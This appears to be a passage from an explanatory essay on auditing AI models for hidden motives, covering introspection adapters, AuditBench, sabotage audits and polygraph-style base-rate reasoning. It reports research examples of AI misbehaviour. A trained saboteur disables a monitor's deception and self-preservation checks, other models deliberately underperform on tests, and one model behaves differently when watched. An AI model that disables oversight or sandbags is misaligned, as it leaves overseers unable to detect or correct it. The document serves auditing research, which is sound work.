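In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that made each of these models describe its own behaviour. Such an add-on can be attached to other models derived from the same original. With it attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time. An auditor using this tool succeeded in 59% of attempts, about the same rate as with the best tool in the revised AuditBench paper.

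In a related experiment, even a very small add-on worked fairly well. Shenoy and colleagues think this suggests that the models already had the information and needed only a little help to report it. If so, most of the AuditBench copies could in some sense report their behaviour but had learned not to.

The add-on did less well at finding a motive. The Llama model that exploited reward models reported 16 of its 52 habits with the add-on and two without it. But it never reported the goal behind all of them, which was to get high scores from reward models. The model may have been unable to report this goal, or the add-on may have been unable to draw it out because the add-on had learned to report only one behaviour per model.

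The add-on also raised many false alarms. It tended to report some of the behaviours from its training even when attached to a model that had none of them. With the add-on attached, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests described such behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, while similar AuditBench models that had not learned to underperform described it in 15.8% of theirs. The difference is useful because human investigators had failed to identify the two models with ten other methods, but a single report of underperformance is much weaker evidence.

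If a model cannot report a motive, prompting it to disclose the motive won't help. The auditor would have to infer the motive from the model's behavior, training data or internal activity.

### Saboteurs that made no effort to hide

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to evade an audit. They also included two versions with no sabotage training, which made false accusations possible. A human auditor, who does the same job for Anthropic's real models, had two hours to judge all five, using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditing agent.

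The auditor classified all five correctly, putting the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm Anthropic above 97% and the chance for each of the other two below 50%. In one transcript, a program that monitored AI models for signs of misconduct kept crashing because it ran out of memory. The saboteur's fix was to make the functions that supplied the signs of deception and self-preservation return nothing.

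The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent usually marked the incriminating transcripts correctly, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of results, because the two innocent models also misbehaved in various ways. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. Averages are therefore a poor way to find rare but serious misconduct.

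Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their usual audit would detect current Claude models openly sabotaging Anthropic. This has some support from a test in which one experienced person audited each of five models once. As the researchers acknowledge, the test provides no evidence that the audit would catch models that hide their intentions.

### Whether the results carry over to natural motives

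Auditors mostly want to find motives that nobody planted. Planted motives are a good substitute only if they are about as hard to find as natural ones, and for the same reasons.

One reason for doubt is that planted behaviours may be unusually strong or narrow. Researchers check that a copy shows the behaviour reliably, which rules out many faint or inconsistent tendencies. The training also concentrates on one subject, and earlier research found that such narrow training can leave obvious traces in a model's internal activity. The AuditBench copies were also playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and a model may store a habit tied to a role differently from one that affects everything it does.

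The documents used to train some copies describe those copies' own behaviour, and text completion may simply reproduce the descriptions. Ordinary training data usually doesn't describe the motives that arise from it, though it may describe the faults of earlier models. The copies trained on conversations are therefore probably the better comparison, and they were much harder to audit.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training method matters when the strength of the behaviour stays about the same. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that copies with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the quirk from the models' internal activity.

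The results still varied greatly with the training method, so differences in how often a copy shows a behaviour can't fully explain why some copies are easy to audit. In their most realistic method, the researchers repeated a stage of the model's original training with the quirk worked into its data, instead of adding the quirk afterwards. Quirks trained this way were often harder to identify, and quirks learned by imitating another copy's conversations were generally harder still. The other training methods had no consistent ranking. Results from small models with harmless quirks also may not apply to large models with dangerous motives.

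Planted motives can be either too easy or too hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. The study examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about when to buy a car. These models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's.

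The researchers then planted the same rules with a gentler training method. The models whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to audit with the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's internal activity points towards partway through its processing. Among 19 of the models from the *Lottery* study, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of .76). Something else about the training could have affected both the models' knowledge and how well the logit lens worked, but an audit method may sometimes fail to detect a planted motive because the training damaged the model.

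The motive that researchers plant in a model may not fully match the motives the model ends up with. Højmark and colleagues checked their contrastive-belief method on a model trained to please users, and about one in eight of the model's answers still stated that it served the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

Most AuditBench targets are behaviours, and an auditor can find a behaviour without finding the motive behind it. An auditor who reports that a model flatters people has succeeded on AuditBench, even without knowing whether the model does so out of stylistic habit or to win approval. In the 2025 exercise, the auditors had to find the goal that connected dozens of habits. This is closer to auditing motives, but the exercise used only one model with one goal.

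The results are still useful, because a method that fails to find a strong, simple behaviour planted in an otherwise normal model probably won't find a faint one that arose naturally. Successes are harder to generalise, because success rates depend heavily on how researchers trained the target model. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of model copies and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a motive of its own, so the lower figure deserves at least as much attention as the higher one.

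It would help to also test audit methods on behaviours that arise more naturally. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a model traits that ordinary training might produce, without showing it any examples of scheming. They found that further training made its behaviour depend much more on whether anyone was watching. They did not run a blind audit of the model. Giving auditors this model alongside similar ones without those traits would show whether methods that find planted behaviours can also find one the model was never shown.

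## Deciding about a single case: base rates and thresholds

Unlike researchers who have planted a motive, a developer about to release a model doesn't know whether it has a hidden motive. The developer has to decide what a worrying test result means for that model, which depends partly on how common such motives are, and the developer can't learn that by testing one model.

### From a test's accuracy to the meaning of a result

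Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a test is right about people with a trait and people without it, respectively. Someone who has just tested positive needs a different figure, the chance that the result is correct. Bayes' rule calculates it from the base rate:

chance that a positive is correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

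The numerator is the share of everyone tested who have the trait and test positive, and the denominator is the share who test positive, whether or not they have the trait.

A worked example in the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows how much the base rate matters. A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The council imagined using one to screen 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a more accurate test than it thought the polygraph could be in practice, and compared two thresholds for failing someone:

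| | Threshold that catches most spies | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The first threshold has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of about 84%. Because loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1, wrongly flagging about 16% of them produces about 200 false alarms for each spy caught.

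The stricter threshold, which requires stronger signs of deception to fail someone, cuts the false alarms to 39 but lets eight of the ten spies pass. The test then classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency that passed everyone without testing them would classify 99.9% correctly.

The same test can be much more useful when a larger share of the people tested are guilty. The council calculated that a positive result from a moderately accurate test is correct 81% of the time when police suspects have a 50% chance of being guilty, but only 0.4% of the time when employees are screened and one in 1,000 is a spy.

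### What the council concluded, and the case for deterrence

The council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough to justify relying on it for security screening in federal agencies. Real screening would probably go worse than the example. All 57 studies the council used to estimate accuracy tested people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes, while a screening examiner has to ask vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information. A determined spy might also learn to control the responses the machine records.

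Passing the test is also weak evidence, because under the stricter threshold it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. Yet the council found that many security officials believe someone who passes is "cleared". It thought that Robert Hanssen, who spied for 15 years while working for the FBI, could have taken three tests in that time and would probably have gone undetected until he had done considerable damage.

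Defenders of screening argue that it deters spies from applying and frightens some people into confessing. The council agreed that this was likely, but noted that these benefits depend on people believing in the polygraph, whether or not it works. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with a bogus pipeline. Deterrence may justify testing people, but it doesn't make the results more trustworthy. An agency would have to keep its employees convinced that the test is accurate while its security officials, who also take it, remained sceptical. The Energy Department, whose screening the council had examined, later cut the number of employees covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

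### Judging one person by an IAT score

Project Implicit, which runs the public IAT website, opposes using scores to judge individuals. Its *Ethical Considerations* rules out using the test to hire people or choose jurors, because a person's score can change between sittings much as their blood pressure can. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek also warned in 2015 that using the test to classify individuals risks many errors, because its correlations with behaviour are small to moderate.

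In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (2021), Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues agree that a single IAT can't diagnose anyone, but they think repeated testing can. In one dataset, the average of eight IATs taken over two years had a reliability of .89, compared with the usual .50 for one test. But a reliable score can still predict behaviour poorly. If one IAT correlates .10 with some behaviour, the average of eight should correlate at about .13. Averaging also doesn't remove anything that affects a person's score every time, such as skill at switching between tasks.

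A common problem in court is that nobody has tested the person accused of bias. Greenwald has appeared as an expert witness for employees alleging discrimination. His *Report of Anthony G. Greenwald, Ph.D* (2017), for a lawsuit against the city of Seattle, states that about 75% of research participants show implicit bias on race and other familiar categories. He offered such findings as a "framework" for judging the facts of the case, which he had learned from the plaintiffs' complaint.

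In *Karlo et al v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2015), an age discrimination case, a federal court in Pennsylvania barred similar testimony from him. According to the Connecticut Employment Law Blog's *Implicit Bias* (2015), the court objected that he couldn't show that visitors to the IAT website represented the population, or that the managers involved had taken the test. The law firm Proskauer's *The Coming Battle Over Implicit Bias in Employment Discrimination Cases* reports that an appeals court upheld the exclusion in 2017.

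General findings might still help jurors who assume that a well-meaning manager can't be biased. But the 75% figure is at most a base rate for scoring above zero on a test, not for making discriminatory decisions, and it applies equally to managers who treated their staff fairly.

Some Italian criminal proceedings have used a version of the IAT to check whether a person's statement is true, according to Caprioli (2024). In this autobiographical IAT, people sort obviously true or false sentences, such as "I'm in front of a computer", along with statements about what they may have done. If someone sorts faster when "I use cocaine" shares a key with true sentences than with false ones, the tester infers that the person uses cocaine.

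Vargo and Petróczi (2013), in *Detecting cocaine use*, tried this on 23 cocaine users and 23 non-users. The test flagged 18 of the users, a sensitivity of 78%, but also 14 of the non-users, a specificity of 39%. If a suspect had a 10% chance of being a user before the test, a positive result would raise that chance to 12.5%.

This study was small, used a shortened test and asked about a habit. The method may work better for a single event. The test's developers have reported accuracy above 90%, and *Implementation of the aIAT for Forensic Purposes* (a review by Crivelli, Zangrossi and Balconi, 2025) concludes that the test's reliability has improved when testers take the recommended precautions. But even if sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, a positive result for that suspect would be as likely to be wrong as right.

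### Running one model thousands of times

Running the same test on an AI model thousands of times removes only random error. If the test's wording resembles the opening of a story about a rogue machine, that resemblance may raise the score in every run.

Suppose the score is out of 100, the random error in one run has a standard deviation of 30 points, and the bias shared by all runs of a test typically amounts to 10 points. The typical total error is:

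√(10² + 30² ÷ number of runs)

This gives an error of about 32 points for one run, 10.4 for 100 runs and 10.0 for 10,000. An auditor who estimated the error only from the variation between the 10,000 runs would put it at 0.3 points. Dividing the same runs among ten tests with unrelated biases would reduce the real error to about 3.2 points, so after the first hundred runs, building another test is better than repeating the old one.

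Repetition can't supply a base rate either. The National Research Council noted that nobody ever knows the exact base rate in screening, but that rough limits are possible. For example, the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. We have no comparable record for hidden motives in AI models. Models from one developer also share much of their training, so ten clean models in a row might reflect one lucky training decision and be weak evidence about the next model if that decision changes.

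Auditors don't know their false-alarm rate well either. The auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' study accused neither of the two innocent models, but an auditor who accuses half of all innocent models would also clear both a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would have to test about 300 innocent models without a false alarm.

### Three assumed base rates

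Suppose an audit flags 80% of models that have a certain hidden motive and 10% of those that don't. These figures and the base rates below are assumptions, chosen only to show how the calculation works. The table gives the chance that a model has the motive after different results:

| Assumed base rate | One test, negative | One test, positive | Two independent tests, both positive | Two correlated tests, both positive |
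|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 47% | 88% | 59% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 7% | 39% | 12% |

Two auditors could agree about the test and its result and still disagree about the model if they assume different base rates. After one positive result, an auditor who assumed a base rate of 50% would be nearly sure of the motive, while one who assumed 1% would think the result was far more likely to be a false alarm. An audit report is therefore more useful if it gives the test's estimated error rates and lets readers apply their own base rates.

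In the last column, the two tests' results correlate at .5 both among models with the motive and among models without it. Both tests would then flag 5.5% of the models without the motive, compared with 1% if the tests were independent. At a base rate of 10%, the second positive result raises the chance of a motive from 47% to 59%, whereas an independent one would raise it to 88%. If the second test always repeated the first one's result, it would add no information. Two monitors built from the same language model could come close to this.

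The council describes two ways of combining tests. An auditor can treat a model as suspect if either test flags it, which misses fewer motives, or only if both do, which raises fewer false alarms. Both strategies work less well when the tests are correlated. Treating a model as suspect if either test flags it would detect 96% of models with the motive if the tests were independent, but only 88% with the correlated tests.

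Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. The council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, and advised that if agencies used it at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. AI auditors have more options, such as reading the model's activity logs or changing what it believes about its grader. These follow-ups work differently from most first tests, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

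### Missed motives and false alarms

A screening test that detects 80% of spies leaves about two out of ten in place. If an AI model has the motive being tested for, a test with the same sensitivity has a 20% chance of missing it in every copy. The developer makes one decision for all the copies, so the errors can't average out. A false alarm also affects every user, who must wait for the model or do without it, though the developer can usually investigate further or retrain the model.

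The right threshold depends on how these costs compare. If the developer's only choice is whether to release the model or withhold it, withholding is better when:

chance of the motive × cost of missing it > chance of no motive × cost of a false alarm

If missing a motive would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should withhold the model whenever the chance of a motive is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. In the example with a base rate of 1%, one positive result is enough to withhold the model, although it is probably a false alarm. At a base rate of 10%, the developer should withhold the model after a positive result and release it after a negative one. At a base rate of 50%, even a negative result leaves an 18% chance of the motive, so this audit could not justify a release. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%, and a positive result at a base rate of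 10% leaves the chance of a motive just below it.

The ratio of 20 is another assumption, and it should vary with the motive and the response. Failing to detect a taste for flattery does less harm than failing to detect a willingness to sabotage security software. A week of extra testing is a smaller sacrifice than abandoning a model, so a much weaker suspicion can justify it. The council similarly noted that wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist is probably a greater loss than wrongly rejecting an airport baggage screener.

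The council declined to calculate an ideal policy for the polygraph, because science offers no common scale for comparing damaged morale with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. It thought that elected officials or their appointees should make such choices. With AI models, a further reason for officials to decide is that a delayed release mostly hurts the developer, while much of the harm from a missed motive could fall on other people. A developer that sets its own threshold therefore has an incentive to set it too high.
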